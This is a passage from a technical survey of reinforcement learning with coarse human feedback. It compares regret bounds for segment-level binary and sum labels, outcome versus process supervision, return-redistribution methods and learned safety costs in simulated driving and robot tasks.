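Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study labels that cover anything from a single step to a whole trajectory. They cut an episode of *H* steps into *m* equal segments and give each segment one label, so the label covers the whole trajectory when *m* = 1 and a single step when *m* = *H*. Each step has an unknown reward between −*r*_max and *r*_max. The agent sees every state and action but learns about the rewards only from the labels.

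A sum label is the segment's total reward plus random noise, which averages zero and is independent from step to step. A binary label is "good" or "bad", and the probability of "good" depends on the segment's total reward *x* through the sigmoid function

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

A segment with a total of 0 gets the label "good" half the time, one with a total of 2 gets it 88% of the time, and one with a total of 10 gets it 99.995% of the time.

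For binary labels, Du and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as √*K* but contains the factor exp(*H*·*r*_max/2*m*). They also prove that this factor is nearly unavoidable. On the hardest problems, once *K* is large enough, every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times

$$\exp\Big(\big(\tfrac12-c_0\big)\tfrac{H r_{\max}}{m}\Big)\sqrt{|S||A|\,mK},$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions and *c*₀ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. For sum labels, their best algorithm has a regret of at most about |*S*||*A*|√(*HK*), and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(|*S*||*A*|*HK*). Neither expression contains *m*, which enters the upper bound only through a logarithm.

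These bounds assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the state. If it has to learn that too, the regret grows by terms that are powers of *H*, |*S*| and |*A*|, but the effect of *m* stays the same.

The table works out the binary case for an episode of 20 steps with *r*_max = 1. The last two columns assume that some algorithm attains the lower bound, with *c*₀ close to zero. They give the relative numbers of episodes and labels needed for the same average loss, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

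| Segments per episode (*m*) | Steps per segment | Factor exp(10/*m*) in the regret | Relative number of episodes | Relative number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 485,000,000 | 485,000,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 44,000 | 88,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 590 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 74 | 740 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 54 | 1,090 |

Cutting the episode in half reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 5,500, even though each episode now needs two labels. Past ten segments, further cuts slightly reduce the number of episodes but increase the total number of labels. By this estimate, the number of labels is smallest at *m* = *H*·*r*_max/2, where a segment's total is at most 2. The bounds for known algorithms have larger powers of *H*, |*S*| and |*A*| than the lower bound, so the true optimum may be at a different *m*.

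### The flat ends of the sigmoid

The exponential factor comes from the shape of *μ*, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope at a total of *x* is 1/(*e*ˣ + *e*⁻ˣ + 2), which is ¼ at *x* = 0 and about two billionths at *x* = 20.

One 20-step drive might have a total of 20 and a slightly worse one a total of 18. If a reviewer labels whole drives, the better drive gets "bad" once in 485 million times and the worse one once in 66 million. The reviewer would have to label tens of millions of drives before the first "bad" appeared, and until then both kinds of drive would have only "good" labels. Each step is worth 1 in the better drive and 0.9 in the worse one, so if the reviewer labels single steps instead, the chances of "good" are 73.1% and 71.1%. A few thousand labels, from a few hundred drives, would be enough to detect the difference.

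The proof of the lower bound uses a problem in which the best action leads to a state that gives a reward of *r*_max at every later step, and every other action leads to a state that gives slightly less. All trajectories are nearly perfect, so the labeller approves almost all of them.

A stricter labeller would remove most of the difficulty. In the model, the sigmoid's midpoint is always a total of zero. If the reviewer's standard were 19, she would approve 73% of the drives with a total of 20 and 27% of those with a total of 18, and a few dozen verdicts on whole drives would distinguish the two groups. So the exponential penalty arises when trajectories are long and their totals are also far from the labeller's standard. For a cost with a limit *b*, verdicts are most informative about trajectories with a total cost near *b*. An untrained agent rarely produces such trajectories, as Chirra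 and colleagues found with long segments in their driving simulator.

Du and colleagues checked the binary result in a small simulation with 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps per episode, *r*_max = 0.5 and 30,000 episodes, averaged over 20 runs. Regret fell rapidly as they increased the number of segments from 1 to 100. As the number of segments falls from 20 to one, the theoretical factor rises from exp(1.25), about 3.5, to exp(25), about 72 billion (the paper omits *r*_max and gives exp(2.5) and exp(50)). Regret could not have risen that much, because an episode's total reward lies between −50 and 50, so no policy can lose more than 100 per episode. The simulation therefore supports the direction and steepness of the effect, but not the exponential over the whole range. Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to its reward estimates, and the formula for the noise uses the sigmoid's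 smallest possible slope. Some of the extra regret with few segments may come from that cautious setting, which another algorithm might avoid.

### Why extra sums add so little

With sum labels, dividing an episode into more segments gives more observations, but each covers less behaviour. Du and colleagues explain that these two effects cancel when the goal is to estimate the episode's total reward, and regret depends only on that total. For example, a reviewer who scores the quarters of a drive 3, 0, 5 and 1 gives more detail about where the reward came from than one who scores the whole drive 9, but the total is the same.

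In their experiment, regret stayed almost constant for small *m* and fell slightly for large *m*, which agrees with the theory. The algorithms are slow, so the experiment was limited to 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes.

The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that every step adds its own noise, which makes the total of a 100-step episode equally noisy whether it arrives as one label or as a hundred. Human errors may behave differently, for example in two ways that the theorem doesn't cover. If a reviewer's error has the same typical size for every label, a hundred labels add up to a total with a hundred times the variance of a single one, so coarse labels are better. If her error is proportional to the length of the segment, as when she misjudges everything by about 10%, the variance of the total falls as 1/*m*, so fine labels are better.

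### Larger problems and the choice of cut points

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states and actions to count one by one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the segment model to problems where *d* known features describe each step, and where both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The bounds follow the same pattern. With binary labels, the regret contains exp(*H*·*r*_max/2*m*), and the lower bound has the full exponent, without the small loss *c*₀, if *r*_max is at least ½. With sum labels, the upper and lower bounds are both about *d*√(*HK*) for any *m*.

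They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory, after it has observed the episode's states and actions but before it receives a binary label for each segment. Apart from polynomial factors, the regret bound grows with the square root of the sum of exp(*ℓ*·*r*_max) over all segments, where *ℓ* is a segment's length. One long segment can dominate that sum. With *H* = 20 and *r*_max = 1, two segments of 10 steps contribute 2*e*¹⁰, about 44,000, whereas segments of 15 and 5 steps contribute about 3.3 million, which makes the bound at least 8.6 times larger. For a given number of segments, equal lengths minimise the bound.

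This does not prove that equal cuts are best, because Liu and colleagues have no matching lower bound for variable segments. They leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could gain from cutting according to the features. Their bound assumes every segment might have the largest total its length allows. Ten uneventful minutes on a motorway therefore count as much as ten minutes of city traffic, even though the motorway total might be near zero, and a verdict is most informative when the total is near zero.

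In their simulations, with 24 steps per episode and 20,000 episodes, equal segments gave the lowest regret and very uneven ones generally did worse. But they used the same cut points in every episode, so they did not test cuts that respond to what the agent did. They also set *r*_max to 0.1. With a reward this small, the exponential factor falls only from 3.3 at one segment to 1.05 at 24, and the lower bound does not apply. They report a substantial drop in regret for binary labels, which is in the direction the theory predicts but is little evidence about whether the effect is exponential.

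### One label per episode

Two earlier papers studied the case *m* = 1, one for each kind of label. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the agent one number at the end of each episode, the sum of its noisy rewards. The agent estimates the reward of each step from these totals by least squares. The totals can't separate the rewards of two steps that always occur together, but this causes no regret, because no policy's total depends on how the reward is split between them.

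The agent also has to try behaviour it is unsure about. One version adds a bonus for uncertain policies, which gives the better guarantee but requires an optimisation that is generally too slow. Another adds random noise to the estimated rewards and then plans as if the noisy rewards were true. This version is practical and works even when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities. Its regret is about |*S*|²|*A*|^{3/2}*H*^{3/2}√*K* when there are at least as many state-action pairs as steps, which is not exponential in *H*. When the transition probabilities are known, Du and colleagues improve the guarantee by a factor of √*H* by starting with a planned round of exploration.

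The learner needs to observe the states and actions in a trajectory, even though it doesn't observe the reward for each step. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and others that if an agent observes only the total reward, its worst-case regret must grow exponentially with *H*.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) replaces the number with a single label, "good" or "bad". The probability of "good" is again a sigmoid of a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. The agent is not given the weights, only an upper limit *B* on their overall size. The regret grows as √*K*, and the paper describes it as polynomial in the horizon, the numbers of states and actions, and a quantity *κ*.

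*κ* is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope and grows roughly as exp(*B*). The regret contains √*κ*. In the 20-step example, the total can reach 20. Because Chatterji and colleagues scale the features to a length of at most 1, *B* must then be at least 20, and √*κ* at least about 22,000. This is the factor in the first row of the table.

Their agent also maximises the probability of a "good" label, whereas Du's agent uses the labels to estimate rewards and then maximises the average total. Suppose one policy always has a total of 3 and another has 0 or 10 with equal chance. The second has the higher average, 5 against 3, but it gets "good" only 75% of the time, against 95% for the first. Maximising the probability of "good" may be the more natural goal for safety, since it resembles the TraCeS requirement that a given share of trajectories be acceptable. But it makes planning harder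 because the best action can depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent that has accumulated a total of 10 can reasonably take risks that would be unwise at 0.

The first algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues may be too slow to run because of the planning it requires. A second algorithm runs efficiently, but its regret grows as *K*^{2/3} and it needs two further assumptions. The features must add up over steps, and the agent must be able to explore every direction in feature space, meaning that for each direction, some policy moves the average trajectory at least a minimum distance that way. The car that accelerates hard exactly when it cuts in violates the second assumption if no policy can separate the two actions, because the difference between their counts is then always zero.

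### When outcome labels are as good as process labels

The same question about coarse labels arises when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. It has drawn attention because of language models, where people can label the final result of a piece of reasoning (an outcome label) or each of its steps (a process label). *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome labels are statistically no worse than process labels, up to powers of *H*, if the recordings cover the relevant steps well enough.

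Their method also uses least squares. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose totals best match the labelled totals. If the labels are exact sums of the step rewards, every trajectory's total lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward is among the candidates, then with high probability the error in the estimated value of a policy *π* is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

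where *n* is the number of labelled trajectories, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and *δ* the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient *C*_sa(*π*) is the largest ratio between how often *π* takes a given step and how often the recorded policy took it. If *π* takes a step that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

Before this result, the natural approach was to compare how often whole trajectories occur, which gives a much larger coefficient. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state contains only the step number, each step of the new policy occurs in half the recordings, so *C*_sa is 2. Its whole trajectory occurs in one recording out of 2²⁰, so the trajectory coefficient is about a million.

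Step-level coverage is enough because recordings that pass through the same state can, in effect, exchange their later parts. Suppose many drives reach the same junction at step 10. What happens afterwards doesn't depend on how they got there, so the data contain many combinations of early and late parts. If a learned reward gets the total for every recorded drive right, its error on the early part can depend only on the junction, and its error on the late part must cancel it. Skalse and colleagues describe this as potential shaping. Because the errors cancel, the total for a new combination is also correct.

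The advantage shrinks when the state contains the whole history. In a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so the last step identifies the entire trajectory and the two coefficients are equal. The same coverage problem affects process labels, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee may be weak for both kinds of label.

The powers of *H* matter in practice too. With *H* = 20, *C*_sa = 2, a million candidate rewards, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 27 million labelled trajectories, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Such bounds usually overstate how many are needed, but "no worse up to powers of *H*" would allow outcome labels to require thousands of times as many trajectories as process labels.

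To train an agent, Jia and colleagues fit the reward on half the recordings, use it to fill in step rewards on the other half, and then apply any training method that expects a reward at every step. This version needs recordings that cover every policy under consideration, because the training method might choose any of them. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences between two trajectories. They also show that, if the learner can restart from intermediate steps, any policy's advantage function (how much better an action is than that policy's average at the same point) can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best.

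Their bound can also be applied to costs in a CMDP. If the error in total cost is at most *ε* for every policy under consideration, a policy whose learned total cost is at most *b* − *ε* has a true total cost of at most *b*. Unlike the guarantee for RLSF, this one doesn't rely on the learned cost being too high on individual steps.

### Why the results agree

| Work | Label | Source of trajectories | Main conditions | Guarantee |
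|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | noisy total per episode | the agent explores | finite states and actions | regret grows as √*K*, with powers of *H* |
| Chatterji and colleagues | yes or no per episode | the agent explores | sigmoid labeller, known features, weights of size at most *B* | regret grows as √*K*, with a factor of roughly exp(*B*/2) |
| Du and colleagues | yes or no, or noisy total, per segment | the agent explores | finite states and actions, sigmoid labeller for yes or no | factor exp(*H*·*r*_max/2*m*) for yes or no, almost no effect of *m* for totals |
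| Liu and colleagues | yes or no, or noisy total, per segment | the agent explores | rewards and transitions linear in known features | same pattern |
| Jia and colleagues | exact total per trajectory | fixed recordings | true reward among the candidates, good coverage of steps | error shrinks as 1/√*n*, with powers of *H* |

The claim that outcome labels are nearly as good as process labels is compatible with an exponential penalty for labelling whole trajectories, because Jia and colleagues' outcome labels are exact totals. Du and colleagues also find that finer labels hardly help when the labels are totals. The scale of the rewards matters as well. If a trajectory's total can't exceed 1, as Jia and colleagues assume, then *H*·*r*_max can be as small as 1, and a sigmoid labeller who gives one verdict per trajectory adds a factor of only exp(½), about 1.6. The penalty becomes severe when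 totals range far beyond the region where the labeller might give either verdict.

### Human minutes, other rules and miscounted sums

Regret is measured over episodes and doesn't include the human time that labelling takes. If most of that time is spent watching the drives, the number of episodes in the first table matters most, which favours cutting the drives as finely as possible. If each verdict takes thought, the number of labels matters more. Efroni and colleagues also mention that a person asked to score every step may refuse, and that users who have to answer more questions may lose patience and give lower scores. None of the bounds accounts for labels that change with the number of questions.

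The bounds also assume labels on every episode, so they don't show how much an agent loses when only one episode in ten is labelled. They count a crash during learning only as lost reward, but the exploring agents deliberately try behaviour whose value is uncertain, which would be unsafe in a real car.

The sigmoid model also poorly describes a labeller who follows the MIL rule and rejects a trajectory for any unsafe step. It can approximate that rule in a 20-step episode if a safe step is worth 0.5 and an unsafe one −19.5. A trajectory without violations then totals 10 and is almost always labelled "good", while one with a single violation totals −10 and is almost always labelled "bad". But *r*_max is now 19.5, so the factor for one label per trajectory is exp(195), or about 5 × 10⁸⁴. Learning is far easier than this factor suggests when violations are rare. If 1% of steps are unsafe, independently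 of one another, 82% of trajectories are labelled "good", and each of those labels shows that all 20 steps were safe. If half the steps are unsafe, only about one trajectory in a million is free of violations, and whole-trajectory labels become nearly useless.

The theorems for sum labels require totals that are exact or have only noise that averages out. The inconsistency that worried Chirra and colleagues would, on its own, only add noise. A systematic error is more harmful. If a reviewer loses count after about ten unsafe steps and writes "ten" for every drive beyond that, she gives the same label to a drive with 12 violations and one with 40. Least squares will then underestimate the cost of the worst behaviour, however many drives she labels.

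## Simulations that recover step-by-step values from trajectory scores

In a simulator, experimenters can check whether a method assigns reward or cost to the right steps, because they know the true value of every step. They give the learner only the total for each trajectory, then compare its step-by-step estimates with the true values. Most such experiments use rewards instead of costs. The most common failure is a model that predicts the totals well but assigns reward or cost to the wrong steps. An agent trained on such a model sometimes performs adequately and sometimes learns nothing useful.

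### How a total gets split

Suppose a drive has three steps: a car approaches a junction, cuts in on another driver and brakes. The true costs are 0, 3 and 0, but the learner sees only the total. Least squares looks for step costs that minimise

$$(3-x_1-x_2-x_3)^2 .$$

The error is zero for 0, 3, 0, but also for 1, 1, 1 and for 5, −1, −1, so these sets of values fit the data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is learned. Gradient descent moves each estimate in proportion to the slope of the error, which is the same for all three estimates. Estimates that start at zero therefore rise together and stop at 1, 1, 1.

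In a second drive, the car approaches in the same way, waits and brakes, for a total of 0. The table shows what three methods learn from the two drives.

| Method | Approach | Cut in | Wait | Brake | Learned total, first drive | Learned total, second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Least squares, starting from zero | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Changes in the predicted total | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
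| Average total, divided by three | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

No method finds the true step costs, but all of them assign a higher cost to cutting in than to waiting, so an agent that only minimizes cost will wait. Least squares and the predicted changes keep the difference between the two actions at its true value of 3, while averaging shrinks it to 1. If cutting in earned a reward of 2, an agent that subtracted the averaged cost from its reward would cut in, even though the true cost outweighs the reward. An agent with a cost limit of 2 would also wrongly accept the first drive.

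If the learner knows that costs are never negative, the second drive is enough to determine the cost of each step. Its total of 0 means that approaching, waiting and braking each cost 0, which leaves 3 for cutting in. The same inference doesn't work for rewards, because positive and negative rewards can cancel to give a total of 0.

### From RUDDER to bagged rewards

These methods, generally called return redistribution, replace one score at the end of an episode with a score for each step. *RUDDER* (2018), an early and influential version, credits each step with the change in a recurrent network's prediction of the total reward, as Gelo and colleagues' method does for costs. In the example, both drives begin with the same approach, so the prediction after the approach is 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. It rises to 3 if the car cuts in and falls to 0 if the car waits, which gives the third row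 of the table.

IRCR, a simpler method from 2020, gives each step the average total score of the trajectories that contain it. Before it is thresholded at ½, RLSF's estimate is the same average taken over yes-or-no labels, so RLSF can be seen as a version of IRCR for binary feedback.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, worked on a practical problem with least squares. To use a single label, the computer has to evaluate every step of the trajectory, which is expensive when there are 1,000 of them. Their method, RRD, evaluates *K* randomly chosen steps out of *T* and multiplies the sum by *T*/*K*. The estimate of the total is right on average but noisy, and the noise adds a second term to the least-squares loss *L*_LS:

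$$L_{\text{RRD}} = L_{\text{LS}} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[T^2\,\operatorname{Var}_{t}(\hat r_t)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big].$$

The extra term penalises uneven splits because it depends on the variance of the predicted step values *r̂*_t within one trajectory. With *K* = 2, the true costs 0, 3, 0 in the first drive produce estimates of 4.5, 0 and 4.5 from the three possible pairs of steps, and a mean squared error of 4.5. The even split gives an estimate of 3 from every pair, so its error is zero. The loss is therefore lower for the even split, which in plain least squares resulted only from the starting point. At *K* = 1, RRD becomes averaging, as in the last row of the table, and at *K* = *T* it is ordinary least squares.

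Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated walking and running robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with *K* = 64 and 30 runs per task. The robots received only the sum of the hidden step rewards, at the last step. RRD generally beat both RUDDER and IRCR. They explain that a distant total is hard to predict, and that RUDDER needs fresh trajectories from the current policy, whereas RRD can reuse old ones. When they subtracted the variance penalty from the loss, the robots did worse in most tasks. They infer that the penalty brings the learned reward closer to the true objective, but the robots' scores alone don't establish this, because smoother rewards can also make training more stable.

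The penalty looks less suitable for costs. A running robot earns some reward at almost every step, so an even split is roughly right, but violations are usually rare. Suppose a 1,000-step drive has 10 unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each. With *K* = 64, the true cost function has a loss of 145 on this drive, all of it from the penalty. A function that gives every step a cost of 0 misses the total by 10 but has a loss of 100. Spreading the total evenly, at 0.01 per step, gives a loss of 0. Comparisons with other drives help separate the costs of safe and unsafe steps, but RRD will tend to set the cost of a rare violation too low, which is the opposite of RLSF's error and more dangerous.

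Later papers claim improvements on RRD. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each episode in two at an arbitrary point, share the total between the parts, and derive step rewards from differences in the expected shares. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) use segments labelled with the sum of their rewards, which they call "bags". Their model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it scores each step using what came before and after it in the bag. This suits verdicts that depend on the outcome, as when a late brake matters only because a collision follows. Tang and colleagues report that their method beats existing ones and that its redistributed rewards resemble the hidden true rewards.

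They also found that the older methods did worse as the bags got longer. In Du and colleagues' theory, the length of a segment hardly matters when labels are sums, but that theory describes a small problem and a learner that uses each sum efficiently. When a neural network has far more step values to estimate than labels, the labels don't fully determine those values, so the estimates also depend on the method's biases, such as RRD's bias toward even splits. Longer bags give those biases more influence.

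Tang and colleagues, like Gelo and colleagues, prove that preserving the totals preserves the best policy, but a trained network preserves the totals only approximately. *EBaReT* (2025), a method for programs that bid for online advertising, preserves them exactly. It divides each bag's total among the steps in proportion to exp(*d*/*β*), where *d* is a score that another network gives the step and *β* controls how uneven the split is. An exponential is never zero, so if the totals were costs, the method would assign some cost to every step in a bag with a positive total, including harmless steps.

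### Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

All of these methods aim to recover a value for each step. Sometimes no such value exists, because a person's opinion of a step depends on what she saw before it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a set of simulated tasks around this problem. They treat a trajectory as a group in the MIL sense, but the group's label is the sum of its step rewards, and each reward may depend on a hidden state *h* that accumulates along the way:

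$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The hidden state might be a fact about the world missing from the recorded state, the viewer's mood, or a bias such as giving extra weight to the end of an experience.

In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns reward in a treasure zone. The learner sees only the agent's position.

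- In Timer, the treasure costs the agent 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the treasure pays nothing until the agent has visited another zone to pick up a key.
- In Charger, the payment grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. In this version, the spacecraft must also spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off again and hover. Each episode lasts 500 steps.

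Early and colleagues compared four networks. The simplest scores each step separately and adds the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for memory. The "embedding space" version processes the whole trajectory and predicts the total from its final memory. It produces no step rewards during training, so the experimenters calculate them afterwards from changes in the predicted total, much as RUDDER does. The "instance space" version outputs a reward at every step and trains on their sum. The last version adds a shortcut that passes the current step's features directly to the output, which leaves the memory free to store information about earlier steps.

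The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over ten repeats, for the Key task and for a smaller test called Dial. In Dial, each item in a sequence turns a hidden dial up or down and carries a number. The reward is that number multiplied by the dial's current value.

| Network | Key, totals | Key, steps | Dial, totals | Dial, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
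| Memory, predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| Memory, predicts each step | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Memory, predicts each step, with shortcut | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

In the Key task, the network that predicted totals best had about ten times the step error of the network with the shortcut, and was hardly better on steps than the one without memory. Its step error also varied widely between repeats, with a standard error of 0.008. These errors arise because the network computes each step's reward as the change in its prediction. The changes always add up to the final prediction, which is all that training corrects, so the intermediate predictions can be badly wrong without affecting the fit. Choosing a model only by its accuracy on held-out totals would therefore have favored this network over those with lower step error.

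Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the network's memory included in the agents' state, and scored them with the true rewards. Without the hidden information, agents did poorly even when they trained on the true reward, since an agent that can't tell whether it has the key can't plan to fetch it. Agents that used the shortcut network came closest to those that had both the true reward and the true hidden state. They outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander, so a learned reward can apparently be easier to learn from than the true one.

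On Lunar Lander, all the agents learned to stay on the pad, but they differed in hovering. The embedding-space network predicted trajectory totals best, yet agents trained on it almost never earned anything for hovering, while agents trained on the shortcut network earned about 200 points for it. Agents trained on the instance-space network without the shortcut also failed to hover, so the method of computing step rewards can't fully explain the difference.

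### When the wrong step gets the credit

The failure on Lunar Lander is surprising because rewarding each step by the change in the predicted total is a form of potential shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that this holds even when the potential depends on the whole history, as a recurrent network's predictions do. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses potential shaping without discounting to reward single turns in a conversation.

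In the three-step example, least squares and the predicted changes both preserve the difference between cutting in and waiting because their errors have this form. The errors of averaging don't have this form.

The theorem can fail to protect a real agent for several reasons. Most agents discount future rewards, which prevents the cancellation, as it does for Gelo and colleagues' costs. The predicted totals may also be accurate only for trajectories like those in the training data. A lander that has just learned to take off produces different trajectories, and the network's predictions for them may be worthless. Finally, the theorem concerns the best policy, not how long an agent needs to find it. If intermediate rewards fluctuate wildly, the agent may stop trying to hover long before it learns that hovering increases its total reward. The experiments on Lunar Lander don't distinguish between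 these explanations.

Early and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the totals of some trajectories. On every measure except the step error in Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the shortcut network did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. They acknowledge that their labels are still easier to learn from than human ones, because people find it hard to give exact totals and can label only a small share of the data. They also limited the memory to two numbers, knowing in advance that two were enough, which nobody would know about a human judge.

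### Episode labels for a robot arm

An agent that learns only from fixed recordings can't test a wrong reward by acting on it. Konyushkova and colleagues compared labels on episodes with labels on steps in this setting, using a robot arm. The arm worked from camera images and had to put an object in a box, insert one, slide one or stack a toy banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps, and half of those episodes were available for learning the reward.

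An episode label marked a recording as successful but did not record when the success occurred. The best method for these labels assumed that every successful episode changed from failure to success at the same moment, *t*₀, and that every unlabelled episode failed throughout. It then split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to correct the labels in the other half. Konyushkova and colleagues gave it 181 to 371 successful episodes per task. The method they compared it with used labels for every step of only 16 to 47 episodes, and also treated all unlabelled episodes as failures.

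Both methods performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, while plain imitation of the successful episodes reached between a third and two thirds of that level. The paper concludes that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes, and that with only 20 to 50, detailed labels could compensate for the smaller number.

The actual saving is smaller than this, because Konyushkova and colleagues also labelled the steps of another 59 to 101 episodes per task to set *t*₀ and to choose among the trained reward models. In every task, that is more than the number of step-labelled episodes used for training. Both methods benefited from these extra labels, so the comparison is fair. But the experiments don't show that episode labels suffice on their own, and an engineer without step labels would have to guess *t*₀.

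In the same experiments, the harm from a wrong reward depended on the training algorithm. The main algorithm, CRR, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. It performed nearly as well with a learned reward as with the true one. Another algorithm, D4PG, achieved reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed on all four with a learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because it uses the reward only to estimate values, and otherwise learns much as an imitator does. An error in the reward can then shift weight from one recorded action to another, but can't easily lead the arm to behaviour that is absent from the recordings. Reward models that classified steps more accurately tended to produce better agents.

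### Learning a cost from trajectories to avoid

Costs are more naturally learned from recordings of things going wrong, such as accidents or conversations that users have reported. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost from 50 trajectories marked as undesirable and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad, without access to rewards or step costs.

SafeMIL groups *K* whole trajectories together, rather than the steps of one trajectory. If a share *α* of the unlabelled trajectories is good, a random group of them contains at least one good trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)^*K*. With *α* = 10%, this probability is 57% for groups of 8, and a good trajectory is almost certain in groups of 128, the size used in the main experiments. A group of undesirable trajectories should therefore have a higher average cost than an unlabelled group, and the network learns step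 costs that produce this difference. The agent then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving each a weight that falls exponentially as its learned cost rises.

In practice, the groups contain pieces of only 5 or 10 steps. Many pieces of an undesirable trajectory are harmless, so the network again receives the same kind of wrong labels that bias RLSF. The comparison partly protects against this, because the cost of a harmless step that is equally common in both sets gets pushed up as often as down. But a harmless step that mostly accompanies violations still gets a high cost.

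The table shows each agent's average total cost minus that of a reference agent trained on the true rewards and costs. The results are averages over five runs. The methods compared include plain imitation of all the unlabelled trajectories.

| Task | Mean cost of undesirable trajectories | Mean cost of good trajectories | Excess cost, SafeMIL | Lowest excess cost among four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
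| Walker, speed limit | 325 | 12 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 167 | 10 | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 221 | 16 | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Goal, avoid hazards | 88 | 12 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Circle, stay inside boundaries | 255 | 12 | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Button, avoid hazards | 174 | 12 | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL did best on four tasks, including all three with a speed limit, and kept most of the reward there. On Circle, its excess cost was eight times that of a rival that compares single trajectories instead of groups, and on Button it was no safer than plain imitation. In the speed-limit tasks, going fast is the violation, so a network that assigns cost to whatever distinguishes the undesirable trajectories will correctly assign it to speed. In the other tasks, a step is unsafe because of where the agent is, and more of the differences between bad trajectories and the rest may be incidental.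 That would explain the pattern, though Burnwal and colleagues don't test it. The averages also hide some bad episodes. On Swimmer, the worst fifth of episodes exceeded the reference cost by 56.

The data made the task easier than it would be with real accident reports. Burnwal and colleagues took the undesirable trajectories from the quarter with the highest total cost and the good ones from the quarter with the lowest, so the unlabelled set contained no borderline cases. They also evaluated only the agents, and didn't compare the learned step costs with the true ones that the benchmark provides. Weighting each step by its own learned cost worked about as well as weighting whole trajectories in the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that the step costs carry some information.

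## Simulations of agents trained under a learned safety limit

SafeMIL's agents imitated a fixed set of recordings. RLSF and TraCeS instead train agents in a simulator and collect new labels during training, so the learned cost and the agent's behaviour change together. Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks and ran RLSF on eight of them. In every case a script computed the labels from the simulator's true cost function, which the learner could not access.

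Most agents stayed within the limit or close to it, and they usually earned well over half the return (total reward per episode) of agents that knew the true cost. But the harder tasks needed much finer labels than one per episode.

### RLSF against an agent that knows the cost

The 11 tasks fall into three groups. In Circle, Blocked Swimmer and Biased Pendulum, the agent must not cross a boundary, although crossing it would often bring more reward. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated runners whose speed limit is half the top speed of an agent trained without a limit. In Goal and Push, a robot has to reach a target or push a block to it without hitting obstacles.

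On the first seven tasks in the table, the limit was zero unsafe steps and each label covered a whole episode. With a limit of zero, the MIL rule and the threshold rule agree, so these labels suit RLSF. On Goal and Push, the limit was 40 or 35 and every step had its own label.

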